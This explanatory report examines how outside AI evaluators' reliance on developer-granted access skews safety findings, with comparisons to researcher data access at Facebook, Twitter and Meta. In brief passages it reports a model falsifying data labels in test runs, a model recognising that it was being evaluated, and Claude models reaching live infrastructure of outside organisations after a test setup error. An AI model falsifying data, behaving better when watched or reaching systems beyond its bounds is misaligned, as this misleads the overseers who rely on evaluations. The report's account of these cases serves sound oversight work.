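# How evaluators' dependence on access granted by AI developers shapes safety findings

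## What must an outside evaluator get from a developer?

AI safety evaluation means testing an AI model, along with the safeguards and procedures around it, to find out whether it could cause serious harm. The models tested are mostly large language models, which are programs that learn from enormous quantities of text and can then write, reason, produce computer code and, increasingly, carry out long tasks without supervision. A small number of companies, the developers, build the most capable models and usually keep their inner workings secret. An evaluator is a person or organization that tests a model or checks a developer's safety claims. Outside evaluators need the developer's permission to examine more than the public product. This permission comes with conditions, called access terms, on what the evaluator may examine, which people may do it, how long they have and what they may publish.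 Governments, customers and the public rely on the results of evaluations, so it matters whether the access terms skew those results.

### What evaluators test, and who they are

Much of the testing concerns what a model can do. Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body of AI developers, describes two stages. Capability assessments test whether a model could, for instance, give substantial help to someone developing a biological weapon, and mitigation assessments then test whether the safeguards against such use work. Evaluators also study propensities, meaning what a model tends to do without being asked, such as deceiving its users or sabotaging their work. Developers publish the results in a system card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is more than 200 pages long and covers topics including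 weapons, cyberattacks, the automation of AI research and signs of misaligned behavior.

Developers save snapshots of a model during training, and they often keep a "helpful-only" version that answers any request, even a harmful one. Evaluators may test these versions, the finished model, or the product with all its filters on. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes outside testing so far as mostly done through an external interface before release, when a bad result can still change the launch. But the risks can begin before release, because developers now use their most capable models inside the company, including models that no customer has seen.

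Developers' own staff do most of the testing. Anthropic, for example, ran most of the evaluations in its system card in-house. Internal teams know the system best, but their employer wants to release it, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes pressure on safety teams to narrow the scope of a test or sign off early. Paid contractors add capacity or specialist knowledge the company lacks, such as a biosecurity expert who designs a test for the developer's own use. Independent third parties choose their own methods and draw their own conclusions. They include METR, a nonprofit that studies how far models can work autonomously, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body.

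*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines an evaluation as independent when the evaluators can use their own judgment about methods and interpretation, and can communicate the results without undue influence from the developer or the infrastructure provider. The paper adds two practical conditions, the ability to run and repeat tests and the institutional continuity to keep doing so. An organization that can publish freely but may lose access next month meets only part of this definition. Pay alone does not distinguish contractors from independent evaluators. OpenAI offers compensation to all its outside assessors, and some decline it, according to the company's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025).

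### What access consists of

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between access to the model, information about it, and time, which discussions of "access" tend to conflate.

Access to the model comes in degrees. With black-box access, an evaluator can only send inputs and read outputs. Gray-box access adds some internal information, such as the full text of the reasoning a model writes before it answers, or the probability it assigns to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). An answer that a model gives once in a thousand attempts usually takes hundreds of attempts to appear, but an evaluator who can read the probabilities can estimate its frequency with far less sampling. White-box access lets evaluators also examine and run analyses on the model's weights (the learned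 numbers that determine its behavior) and its activations (the intermediate values it computes while processing an input). Evaluators may also ask for fine-tuning, which is further training on examples they choose, to draw out abilities that ordinary questions don't reveal.

The boundaries between tiers are partly a matter of convention. Charnock and colleagues place the reasoning text in the black-box tier and ordinary fine-tuning in the gray-box tier. They then combine model access, information and time into three access levels, AL1 to AL3.

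| Level | Access to the model | Information about the model | Time before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries, reasoning text, helpful-only versions, safety filters on or off | Dual-use topics in the training data, standing instructions to the model, brief statements about internal test results, details of safeguards | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Adds fine-tuning, token probabilities, control over sampling, the filters' responses | Adds the developer's test methods and deployment settings | At least 20 business days |
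| AL3 | Adds activations, fine-tuning with custom objectives, direct access to the filters | Adds a detailed breakdown of training data, full internal reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days |

Strength in one column does not make up for weakness in another. Some hidden flaws are very hard to find through queries, even with the entire training dataset, and deep access to a model's internals is of little use to a team that has only a few days. Practice lags most visibly on time. The 20 days come from the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, but METR had 10 business days with Claude Mythos 5.1, and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed commercial model.

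Access can also extend beyond the model. Charnock and colleagues list documents, staff and internal infrastructure in their paper on embedded assessments, in which outside evaluators work within a developer's offices or systems. This access matters because some risks depend as much on the company as on the model. For example, they can depend on whether anyone monitors the AI agents that work on the company's code, and on what those agents have permission to do. METR's access has varied between assessments. For its assessment of Mythos 5.1, it relied mainly on scores from 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic employee, and supplemented these with its own tests, so the 10 days constrained it less than they would have constrained a team starting from nothing. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which concerns Anthropic's risk report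 of February 2026, the company supplied five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning.

The developer nearly always decides which of these an evaluator gets. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the leading companies largely control what is assessed, who does the testing, who pays and what is made public, whether they invite an evaluator or commission one. The industry's own statements are consistent with this. OpenAI provides models that are ready for the public by default, and grants more access when it thinks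 an evaluation needs it. The Frontier Model Forum recommends that assessors receive "only the minimum information necessary". Anthropic and Google DeepMind promise outside testing in their safety frameworks "as appropriate". Legal duties are only beginning to limit this discretion.

### Four routes from dependence to skewed findings

Evaluators' dependence on a developer's permission could distort findings through selection, measurement, publication or anticipation. These distortions have different remedies, and evidence about one is often of little use for judging the others.

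Selection is the developer's choice of which evaluators get access. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes rigorous outside evaluation as concentrated in a handful of well-resourced organizations, so there are few to choose from. If a developer prefers evaluators whose methods or temperament it likes, the published record will be skewed, even though every evaluator reports exactly what it saw.

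The access evaluators get limits what they can detect. A team with a query interface and a few days cannot run tests that take a month or require a view of the model's internals. Charnock and colleagues expect limited access to produce more false negatives, or missed dangers. They also expect more false positives, which work against the developer, because a hurried team cannot rerun a doubtful test or learn enough of the context to discount it.

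Even when an evaluator has found and documented a problem, limits on publication can keep readers from learning of it. The sample contract terms that OpenAI released in 2025 require assessors to submit their work for review and get written approval before publishing. OpenAI cites confidentiality and factual accuracy as its reasons. Brundage and colleagues note that such contracts are usually bespoke and that the public rarely sees their terms, which makes it hard to tell how often developers use this kind of power for other purposes.

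An evaluator who hopes to be invited to test the next model may avoid an awkward question or soften a sentence, even if nobody has asked them to. Adan and colleagues, drawing on Meredith Whittaker's 2021 account of researchers who depend on the technology industry, describe an implicit pressure to avoid findings that might jeopardize future access.

Only some of these effects involve an evaluator becoming less honest. Anticipation does, at least in its stronger forms. Publication does only if the evaluator accepts a cut and lets readers believe the report is complete. Selection and measurement can produce a misleading record even when evaluators are completely honest. An evaluator's good character, or a history of publishing results that a developer disliked, is therefore a fair answer to the worry about anticipation but not to the worry about measurement.

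### What a null finding is worth

The measurement problem most affects null findings, in which evaluators looked for a danger and did not find it. The value of a null finding depends on the test's detection power, which is the probability that the test finds a problem when one exists.

An illustrative calculation, not based on any actual model, shows this dependence. Suppose an informed observer puts the chance that a new model has some dangerous trait at 20% before testing, and the test never raises a false alarm. Out of 1,000 such models, 200 have the trait. A test with 90% detection power catches 180 of them and misses 20. The 800 harmless models also pass, so 20 of the 820 models that pass are dangerous, or about 2.4%. A test with 30% power catches 60 and misses 140, so 140 of the 940 models that pass are dangerous, or about 15%. The evaluator would report "we found no evidence of the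 trait" in both cases, but the observer's estimate of the risk should fall from 20% to about 2.4% after the first test and only to about 15% after the second.

In general, for a prior probability *p* and detection power *d*, and still without false alarms:

P(trait | null finding) = *p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)]

Put differently, a null finding multiplies the odds of danger by 1 − *d*. If *d* is zero, the observer has learned nothing.

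The formula also implies that limited access weakens findings of safety more than findings of danger. If false alarms are impossible, a finding of danger is conclusive however weak the test, so an evaluator who finds a danger despite poor access deserves full belief. Real tests do raise false alarms, which makes the difference smaller but doesn't remove it.

Publication and anticipation can be included in the same calculation. A clean report's value to a reader depends on the chance that evaluators would both detect an existing danger and publish it. If a test has 90% power, but a third of adverse findings are dropped before publication without a trace, the effective power for the reader is 60%. A clean report then leaves the risk at about 9%, rather than 2.4%.

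According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Apollo Research had three days with a near-final version of the model and could read its reasoning on two of them. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. But at the highest reasoning setting, Astra remarked in about half of the samples that it was being evaluated, and a model that recognizes a test may behave better in it than elsewhere. Because of this evaluation awareness and the short testing window, Apollo did not consider the low rates substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction. Only the short window was a matter of access terms, since more time would not by itself have stopped Astra from recognizing tests. To OpenAI's credit, it published the caveat in its own document. Six days after release, it added a similar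 one about its own alignment tests, saying that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

### Why developers limit access

Developers have legitimate reasons to restrict this access. Helpful-only models and details of safety filters would help attackers, and outside testing can itself go wrong. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* reports that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside evaluation partner left test systems connected to the internet, after which Claude models reached the live infrastructure of three organizations. Trade secrets can also leak, since token probabilities alone may let an outsider work out a model's size and architecture, and an evaluator who serves several competitors carries knowledge between them. Some of OpenAI's in-house tests derive from users' conversations, so letting outsiders inspect them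 raises privacy concerns. Supervising visitors takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues think safeguards used in other industries can deal with most of the security and staffing problems. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise considers the security risk limited where evaluators work through secure infrastructure, but it reports a gap between the infrastructure that is possible and what developers have put in place.

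## What happened to research that relied on data granted by social media platforms?

Researchers who study social media have relied on companies' permission for much longer than outside testers of AI models, who began only a few years ago, and they have seen what happens when a company withdraws it. Facebook, Twitter and their competitors hold the records of what people post, see and click. Outsiders usually obtained these records through an application programming interface (API), which lets a program request data automatically. *Post-Post-API Age* (Mimizuka, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes how platforms voluntarily opened APIs from about 2010, mostly to serve businesses. Research was an incidental benefit, although Twitter later built special access for academics. The companies decided what data to include and could change or close access at any time. Mimizuka and colleagues call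 this "independence by permission", a phrase they take from Wagner's analysis of Meta's 2020 election study.

### Social Science One

In 2018, news broke that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained the personal data of tens of millions of Facebook users. Facebook then restricted its API so severely that researchers could no longer collect data systematically without breaking its terms. That year Gary King, a political scientist at Harvard, and Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, set up Social Science One to give researchers a new way to get the data. Facebook, hoping to win back some trust, would supply figures on how links spread so that academics could study the effect of social media on elections and democracy. Social Science One would choose the researchers without Facebook's involvement, and Facebook would have no right to approve findings before publication.

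The founders thought preparing the data would take two months, but it took twenty. King and Persily write in *Unprecedented Facebook URLs Dataset now Available for Academic Research* that they spent most of this time negotiating over privacy law and waiting for Facebook to build secure systems. Facebook sometimes held that European data protection law and its own settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) barred researchers from analyzing individuals' data, even with identities removed. King and Persily disagreed, but acknowledged that Facebook had been fined $5 billion after Cambridge Analytica and would bear the consequences if their reading of the law was wrong.

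The dataset that Facebook released in February 2020 covered 38 million web addresses that users had shared publicly more than 100 times between January 2017 and July 2019. For each address, researchers could see how many people had viewed, clicked or shared it, broken down by traits such as country, age and gender. Facebook protected the counts with differential privacy, a technique that adds enough random noise that nobody can work out what any one person did.

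The noise hides individuals, but it also biases ordinary statistics. Evans and King (2022), in *Statistically Valid Inferences from Differentially Private Data Releases*, warn that it can weaken an effect, exaggerate it or even reverse its sign. The simplest case is a researcher who fits a straight line to see how one quantity depends on another, when the explanatory quantity contains noise. If *V* is the real variance of that quantity and *N* is the variance of the noise, then in a large sample:

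estimated slope ≈ true slope × *V* / (*V* + *N*)

If the noise Facebook added to a quantity varies as much as the quantity itself, the estimated effect is half its true size. When an analysis includes several noisy quantities, the error in one estimate also affects the others, and a positive effect can appear negative. Researchers knew how much noise Facebook had added, so Evans and King could devise corrections that remove the bias but widen the margins of error. The noise still hid small groups, making some valid research questions impossible to answer. King and Persily compared the result to working with a large sample instead of the whole population, and added that "the original data is not on offer".

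The threshold of 100 public shares was another privacy measure, and its effects were harder to foresee. In a 2022 addendum to *Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data*, Allen, Mobius and colleagues compared Facebook's dataset with a representative sample from Nielsen, the audience measurement company. Fake news accounted for 2.5% of clicks from Facebook in December 2018 in the Nielsen sample, but 10% in Facebook's dataset. Among links that people viewed, those to fake news were more likely than others to be shared publicly, so they passed the threshold more often.

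The threshold also distorted trends over time. *Unexpected consequences of a simple threshold* compares monthly figures for 46 countries from 2017 to 2021 and finds that countries with very different circumstances had almost identical curves. The likely cause is that Facebook changed how it ranked posts, which altered the number of links that reached 100 shares. The peak in early 2020 was largely the end of a rise that had begun in mid-2019, but a researcher could easily have attributed it to the COVID-19 pandemic.

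### The missing half of Facebook's US users

Researchers knew about the noise and the threshold, but Facebook had not disclosed a flaw in the Social Science One data. Fabio Giglietto, a social media researcher at the University of Urbino in Italy, found it in the summer of 2021 by comparing the data with figures Facebook had published about its most popular posts, according to *Facebook accidentally gave misinformation about misinformation to researchers* (Smith, 2021). In September, Facebook admitted that it had left out all US users with no detectable political leaning, about half of its US users. The error had gone unnoticed for about a year and a half.

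King told the *Washington Post* that at least 110 researchers had received the flawed data and that dozens of papers relied on it, according to an excerpt in Slashdot's *Facebook Admits It Sent Misinformation Researchers Flawed Data*. Studies of other countries were unaffected. Some researchers said they had lost months of work and that doctorates were at risk, and one reportedly worried that Facebook was deliberately undermining the research.

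Allen and colleagues, who had published their original study only weeks earlier, reran it on corrected data. The share of clicks that went to fake news fell from 10% to 7%. They also got 7% when they applied the 100-share threshold to the Nielsen sample, so the threshold accounted for most of the gap between 2.5% and 10%, and the missing users accounted for the rest. Their main conclusion, that the dataset overstated fake news, still held, but the overstatement fell from about fourfold to about threefold.

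In this study at least, the error made Facebook look worse than it was, which is evidence against deliberate manipulation. But Allen and colleagues could measure the error's effect only because they had an independent sample and Facebook invited them to use the corrected data early. King said the effect on other papers could range from negligible to serious, and that nobody could tell which until Facebook supplied the corrected data.

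At the launch in 2020, King and Persily reported that Facebook had kept its promises to stay out of choosing researchers and approving papers. Those promises protected against biased selection and censorship, two ways dependence can skew a record, but not against a faulty measurement that everyone shared. Cody Buntain, a researcher in the group, said afterwards that the group should have demanded that Facebook do more to show the data were valid.

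### The NYU Ad Observatory

Researchers can avoid relying on a company's data by collecting their own. The Ad Observatory, a project at New York University, asked volunteers to install a browser extension that copied the political ads they saw on Facebook, along with the company's explanation of why they were shown each ad. In August 2021, Facebook disabled the project's accounts, apps and pages, as well as the researchers' personal accounts.

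Clark (2021) gave Facebook's reasons in *Research Cannot Be the Justification for Compromising People's Privacy*: the extension broke the company's rules against scraping (the automated copying of data from web pages) and gathered information about people who had never installed it. Clark added that Facebook had warned the researchers before they launched the tool in 2020, sent a formal notice that October and offered them official data on election ads. The *Columbia Journalism Review* reported the researchers' reply that they took care not to collect names, user ID numbers or friend lists, and that the volunteers had installed the extension willingly.

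Facebook's official data was a poor substitute. An August 2021 letter published by the Office of Senator Warner (2021) cited reports that the data covered only the three months before the November 2020 election and left out ads seen by fewer than 100 people. Researchers need those ads to study how advertisers target small groups.

Clark's post had presented the ban as in line with the privacy program that Facebook ran under its FTC settlement. Within days Samuel Levine, acting director of the FTC's Bureau of Consumer Protection, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that the settlement did not require the ban and allowed exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. Facebook had by then conceded that the settlement did not require the ban. Levine hoped that Facebook was not using privacy as a pretext, but he did not rule on whether the extension had collected bystanders' data. Tech Policy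 Press' *Facebook, NYU, and the "risks" of public interest research* includes the view of a contributor who had discussed such cases with Facebook employees for years. He thought the privacy argument was sincere but incomplete, because the company also considered how research might affect its reputation and finances. Outsiders can rarely tell how much each consideration counted. The researchers did not rely on Facebook to supply data, but they still needed Facebook accounts.

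### Twitter's prices

Twitter gave researchers far more access than Facebook did. It opened its API in 2006, and for more than a decade researchers could use it mostly for free. According to Computing's *Twitter confirms*, the academic plan let approved researchers retrieve 10 million tweets a month and search the full archive. More than 17,500 academic papers had used data from the API since 2020, according to a letter from US lawmakers that Representative Trahan's office published.

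In February 2023, a few months after Elon Musk bought Twitter, the company announced that it would end free access to its data. Twitter, which Musk soon renamed X, wanted revenue. Mimizuka and colleagues add that platforms had become more cautious about giving away users' posts because the posts had become valuable as training data for large language models.

| Plan | Price per month | Posts per month | Cost per 1,000 posts |
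|---|---|---|---|
| Academic access, until 2023 | Free | 10 million | $0 |
| Basic plan, 2023 | $100 | 10,000 | $10 |
| Middle plan, until 2026 | $5,000 | 1 million | $5 |
| Largest enterprise plan, 2023 | $210,000 | About 200 million | About $1 |
| Pay-per-use, 2026 | No subscription | Up to 3 million | $5 |

Under Twitter's new pricing, the smallest customers paid the most per post. Before the change, researchers could also buy a random tenth of all tweets, about a billion a month, at low cost. In an open letter reprinted in full in Nieman Lab's *Among all of his mistakes, don't forget Elon Musk is singlehandedly crushing* (2023), the Coalition for Independent Technology Research calculated that the largest new plan offered 80% less data at about 400 times the price. Researchers who answered the coalition's questionnaire listed more than 250 projects in jeopardy and said at least 76 long-term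 efforts, including dashboards and software that other people relied on, would end. These were forecasts by people who stood to lose access, made before the prices took effect, so they do not show how many projects closed.

Later evidence suggests that losing access to platform data did harm research. *Social Media Bot Detection Research (2025)*, a literature review, reports that studies of X now have to rely on old datasets and that research has slowly begun to move to other networks. Without current data, researchers cannot reliably check whether their bot-detection methods still work.

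The review also notes that most studies of social media, including those of bots, had used Twitter. Facebook was much larger and more consequential, but Twitter's data was available. Rebekah Tromble of George Washington University had already called Twitter "the most (over-)studied social media platform" and attributed this to its relatively open data. Each study may have been accurate about Twitter, but a reader who took them together as evidence about social media in general would have a distorted picture, and the distortion would change whenever a company changed its prices for data.

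In early 2026 X replaced its fixed plans with a charge for each post. X lists the price as half a cent, the same price per post as the old $5,000 plan. Small projects benefit, since 10,000 posts now cost $50. The 10 million posts a month that academics once got free would cost $50,000 at this rate, but X caps pay-per-use customers at 3 million and directs anyone who needs more to an enterprise plan. Roboin's *X shifts API to Pay-Per-Use; free plan effectively discontinued* (2026) reports that X kept free access only for what it calls "for-good public utility apps".

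### CrowdTangle and its replacement

CrowdTangle was the most widely used tool that Facebook offered outsiders for seeing activity on its platforms. It tracked which public posts on Facebook and Instagram attracted likes, comments and shares. Facebook bought it in 2016, made it free and trained academics and journalists to use it. *Examining (Political) Content Consumption on Facebook Through Data Donation (2024)* found 2,740 papers on Google Scholar that mention it.

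In 2020, *New York Times* reporter Kevin Roose used Facebook's data tool CrowdTangle to run an automated Twitter account that listed the pages behind the most popular links on Facebook each day. Right-wing commentators regularly dominated the list, which embarrassed Facebook's executives. They objected that likes and comments do not measure how many people see a post. The company, renamed Meta in 2021, closed CrowdTangle on August 14, 2024, less than three months before the US presidential election. More than 170 people and organizations had asked it to wait until January.

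Engadget's *Meta killed CrowdTangle, an 'invaluable' research tool* says Meta closed the tool because what it revealed was inconvenient. The sequence of events fits that explanation, but it also fits Meta's account that it was replacing an aging tool that could not measure reach with one that would satisfy European law. Meta's technical objection had some merit, and the replacement does report how many people viewed a post. The company's claim that CrowdTangle had never been meant for research is harder to accept. Alice Marwick of the University of North Carolina recalled that Facebook staff had trained academics to use it and had been enthusiastic about their work.

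Researchers who used CrowdTangle now have to apply for access to its replacement, the Meta Content Library. Tens of thousands of people had used CrowdTangle, but Meta had reportedly admitted only several hundred to the library by the time CrowdTangle closed. Most journalists cannot apply, because Meta accepts only academic and nonprofit researchers. *Meta Is Getting Rid of CrowdTangle* (CJR, 2024), a joint investigation, compared the two tools on eleven topics and found that the library had fewer features. Library users could search comments and short videos, which CrowdTangle had not offered, but they could not freely export data, follow a post's performance over time or link directly to public posts.

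The restriction on exports ended some projects' Facebook coverage. *Building a Media Ecosystem Observatory from Scratch (2025)* describes the system of a Canadian team that had collected Facebook posts by politicians and news outlets since early 2022. Researchers have to analyze the library's data inside a secure environment, which the team's software could not do. The team wrote its own scraper for Instagram, but Facebook's structure made scraping harder, so the team's Facebook data ends on the day CrowdTangle closed.

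Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, later checked the library's coverage from the outside. They set up a test account that mostly interacted with political content on Instagram during the 2024 US election campaign and recorded every post Instagram recommended to it. They then worked out how many of those posts came from accounts with too few followers for researchers to be given access to their posts under Meta's successive rules.

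| Minimum followers | In force | Share of recommended posts excluded |
|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | Until November 2024 | 49% |
| 1,000 | From November 2024 | 11% |
| 100 | From November 2025 | 2.5% |

Meta has therefore closed most of this gap. The library now admits far smaller accounts than CrowdTangle did, which was also limited to pages and groups with more than 25,000 followers. A single test account during one election cannot give a reliable figure for Instagram as a whole, but the direction of change is clear.

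The library still has other gaps. When Bekavac and Mayer opened one Instagram post in a browser, Instagram sent 236 data fields, while the library's API returned 100. Meta does not document the missing fields, but judging by their names, some appear to record content warnings, fact-checks and decisions to limit a post's spread. Researchers would need such information to study how the company handles harmful posts.

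Researchers must also delete their copies of posts that later disappear from the platform, and certify that they have done so. This protects users who change their minds, but it also removes evidence of what people saw. TikTok has a similar rule, and in a parallel test there, 54% of the political posts were still online at the last check, compared with 79% of the others. Bekavac and Mayer could not tell how many of the missing posts moderators had removed and how many users had deleted. Either way, someone who repeats a study a year later will work with a different and probably less contentious set of posts.

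Researchers in 2026 have more legal backing than they had when CrowdTangle closed. Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, the European Commission has fined X €120 million for failing to give researchers enough access, and has made preliminary findings against Meta and TikTok.

### How far the comparison with AI models holds

Any customer can query a released AI model, which makes findings about it easier to check than findings from platform data. Nobody outside Facebook could recount the clicks of the missing US users. If an evaluator reports that a public model refuses a certain kind of request, anyone with an account can check by sending it the same request a thousand times. Bekavac and Mayer did something similar with their test accounts, but each account shows only its own feed, and no practical number of feeds would reveal what all users clicked. Evaluators can also run experiments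 by changing one sentence of a prompt and keeping everything else the same, whereas someone with a platform's logs mostly has to interpret what has already happened.

This safeguard covers only what customers can buy, which excludes models before their release, models that the developer uses only internally, versions without safety training and the developer's own documents. Evaluators who examine these are in much the same position as the Social Science One researchers. When METR reviewed Anthropic's risk report, for example, it relied partly on passages and answers that the company supplied. An accidental omission from such material could go unnoticed for as long as Facebook's did. Evaluators can sometimes copy Giglietto's method by repeating their pre-release tests on the public model, but only if the developer releases one. A large discrepancy between the results would suggest that the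 developer had supplied a different version or had changed the model since.

AI developers are also unlikely to cut off ordinary queries for everyone, because they earn money from them. X, by contrast, could shut out researchers and keep its main business, advertising. Prices for queries therefore exclude fewer people than X's prices did, although a university group may still be unable to afford thousands of runs of a long task. Special access is easier to withdraw. Like CrowdTangle, it takes staff time, brings in little or no revenue and sometimes produces embarrassing results, though a favorable outside report may help sell a model. A developer can also ban one researcher's account without closing everyone else's, as Facebook did to researchers at NYU.

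The reasons for secrecy also differ. Facebook said it was mainly concerned about users' privacy, which it could protect by adding noise to the data, though this made the data less useful for research. AI developers worry more about attackers and competitors. Adding noise to a dataset does little to address a company's fear that its model's weights will be stolen, so the technical compromise behind Social Science One has no direct equivalent in AI evaluation.

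Outside AI researchers probably drift toward whatever is open, much as social media researchers did. They can freely examine a model's internals only if the developer has published the weights. What outsiders know about the internals of AI models therefore comes largely from open ones, and it may apply to closed models no better than studies of Twitter applied to Facebook.

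## Did Meta's permission shape the 2020 election study?

In early 2020, researchers at Facebook proposed to Social Science One that outside academics work with company staff on experiments during that year's US presidential election. The experiments would change what randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users saw and survey them about their political views. Facebook, which later became Meta, gave the academics strong guarantees against interference, and an independent observer watched the collaboration for three years. The US 2020 Facebook and Instagram Election Study is therefore a good test of how much such guarantees can achieve.

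### Who controlled the research

Talia Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the academic team. Both chaired advisory committees at Social Science One. *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook* (González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues, 2024), a later paper from the project, reports that Stroud and Tucker recruited the other 15 academics, almost all from those committees, and that Meta had no say in the choice. Nine of the 17 academics declared research grants from Meta, though some team members were longtime critics of the company.

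The academics proposed research ideas and Meta's researchers advised on what was feasible. Together they settled on four areas: misinformation and political knowledge, polarization, participation, and beliefs about democracy and the election's legitimacy. Academic lead authors had the final say on each paper's design and text. They also preregistered the studies, filing their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting data so that nobody could later choose the analysis that gave the most convenient answer.

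Meta could reject a proposed study on legal, privacy or feasibility grounds, and it refused to let the academics invent new features to test. Once the results were in, it could request changes only to protect confidential or personal information or to meet legal obligations. This power was much narrower than the right of written approval in OpenAI's sample terms for evaluators. For the 2024 paper, Meta asked for corrections to the description of its policy on accounts that repeatedly share misinformation. The draft had implied that Facebook groups faced penalties after two violations, when the number was three. The correction presumably made the paper more accurate, but it also shows that the academics relied on Meta for basic facts about the system they were studying.

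Meta paid for the research, but the academics took no money from it for their work on the project, not even for student assistants. Tucker told the reporter Kurt Wagner (2020) that this was "crucial to our independence". But staying off Meta's payroll also kept them from handling the raw data, which academics who collaborate with social media companies often get access to by becoming temporary employees. Meta's staff handled the raw data instead and ran most of the initial analyses. The academics reviewed the code, watched some of the work through screen sharing and, where possible, repeated analyses on data without personal identifiers inside Meta's secure system. NORC, a survey organization at the University of Chicago, conducted the surveys.

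### What the experiments found

The project published its first four papers in July 2023. Three of them reported experiments that ran for three months around the election. According to *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023), Meta advertised the study of reshared posts to 14.6 million Facebook users, and 193,880 of them agreed to take surveys and share their activity.

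Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, replaced the algorithm's ranking with a feed that showed the newest posts first. Participants spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram. On Facebook, the share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds, while uncivil content fell by almost half. Neither polarization nor political knowledge changed significantly.

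*Reshares on Social Media Amplify Political News* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes a second experiment, which removed all reshared posts from participants' Facebook feeds. Participants saw less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, and knew less about current events. Their political attitudes again did not change significantly.

*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) tested the idea that social media traps people in echo chambers. For about half of 23,377 participants, Facebook showed fewer posts from friends, pages and groups that shared the participant's political leaning. On a typical day, the average participant in this group saw 92 such posts out of 255, compared with 143 out of 267 in the control group. Nyhan and colleagues found no measurable effect on any of eight preregistered measures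 of political attitudes. They could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more, which is small compared with how much people's answers ordinarily differ.

| Facebook feed | Content from like-minded sources | Content from sources of the opposite leaning |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary algorithm (control) | 53.7% | 20.7% |
| Chronological | 48.1% | 18.7% |
| No reshared posts | 51.1% | 19.7% |
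| Fewer like-minded sources | 36.2% | 27.9% |

These results have limits unrelated to access. Three months may be too short to undo the effects of years on Facebook, and it is hard to change people's minds during a bitter presidential campaign. People with a chronological feed also saw posts from friends whose feeds still used the algorithm. Still, two later experiments from the project had similar results. Researchers paid people to leave Facebook or Instagram for six weeks before the election and found no significant effect on polarization.

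### Independence by permission

The project appointed Michael Wagner, a professor of journalism at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, to observe its work. He attended 350 online meetings, conducted 41 interviews and read drafts, emails and the project's governing documents. His assessment, "Independence by Permission", appeared in *Science* alongside the first papers. He called the studies "rigorous, carefully checked, transparent, ethical" and trustworthy, but concluded that the project should not be a model for future collaborations.

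Wagner explained why in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*. He thought independent researchers should not depend entirely on the company for funding, and that they should have the raw data, be able to learn from insiders how the platform works, and help decide which work comes first. The project did not meet the first two conditions and only partly met the others.

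Wagner's concern about inside knowledge is the most relevant to evaluators. Former Meta employees told him that the company's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything else they knew, so an outsider had to know enough about Meta's systems to ask the right question. The lead academics on one paper had wanted data on who was connected to whom, and Meta had told them they could not have it. After *Science* accepted the paper, one of the academics said they regretted not having the data, and a Meta researcher replied that they could have used network data. Meta was giving another team on the project a different kind of network data from the kind these academics had wanted. Wagner could not tell whether Meta's staff had held back or the two sides had misunderstood each other. When it came to methods, however, he saw Meta's researchers eagerly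 offer suggestions.

Meta also influenced the order of the papers. Its researchers recommended finishing the experiments first, and told Wagner that they expected these to show the smallest effects. As a result, the first papers led to headlines that largely cleared Facebook of blame. But starting with the experiments also made sense because they were easier to analyze than the other studies and more likely to interest a leading journal, and the academics agreed to the order. Wagner thought the evidence was consistent with an attempt to manage the news but did not prove one.

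Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said the papers added to research showing little evidence that key features of the company's platforms "alone" cause harmful polarization. *Science* objected to his interpretation, and Wagner agreed, pointing out that no serious researcher had argued that social media was the sole cause. The academics had no control over Meta's publicity, although Stroud and Tucker persuaded the company not to release Clegg's statement before the papers came out.

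Meta said in its announcement, *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023), that the academics had "full operational and intellectual independence". Wagner and several of the academics told the Columbia Journalism Review that Meta had provided virtually all the data they requested and had not tried to influence the research. These accounts are strong evidence against censorship, but weaker evidence that the academics knew everything they needed to know, because they could request only information they knew existed.

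### The emergency changes to the news feed

Before the election, Facebook staff prepared 63 emergency measures, which they called "break the glass" measures, to slow the spread of harmful posts if unrest broke out. Two days before the experiments began, Clegg told *USA Today* that contingency plans existed but would not describe them. González-Bailón and colleagues later used a leaked congressional memo and news reports to reconstruct part of what followed. On October 9, Facebook began to slow the spread of links to unfamiliar websites. On November 5, two days after the election, it demoted posts containing keywords associated with claims of voter fraud, as well as posts from users who had repeatedly shared misinformation.

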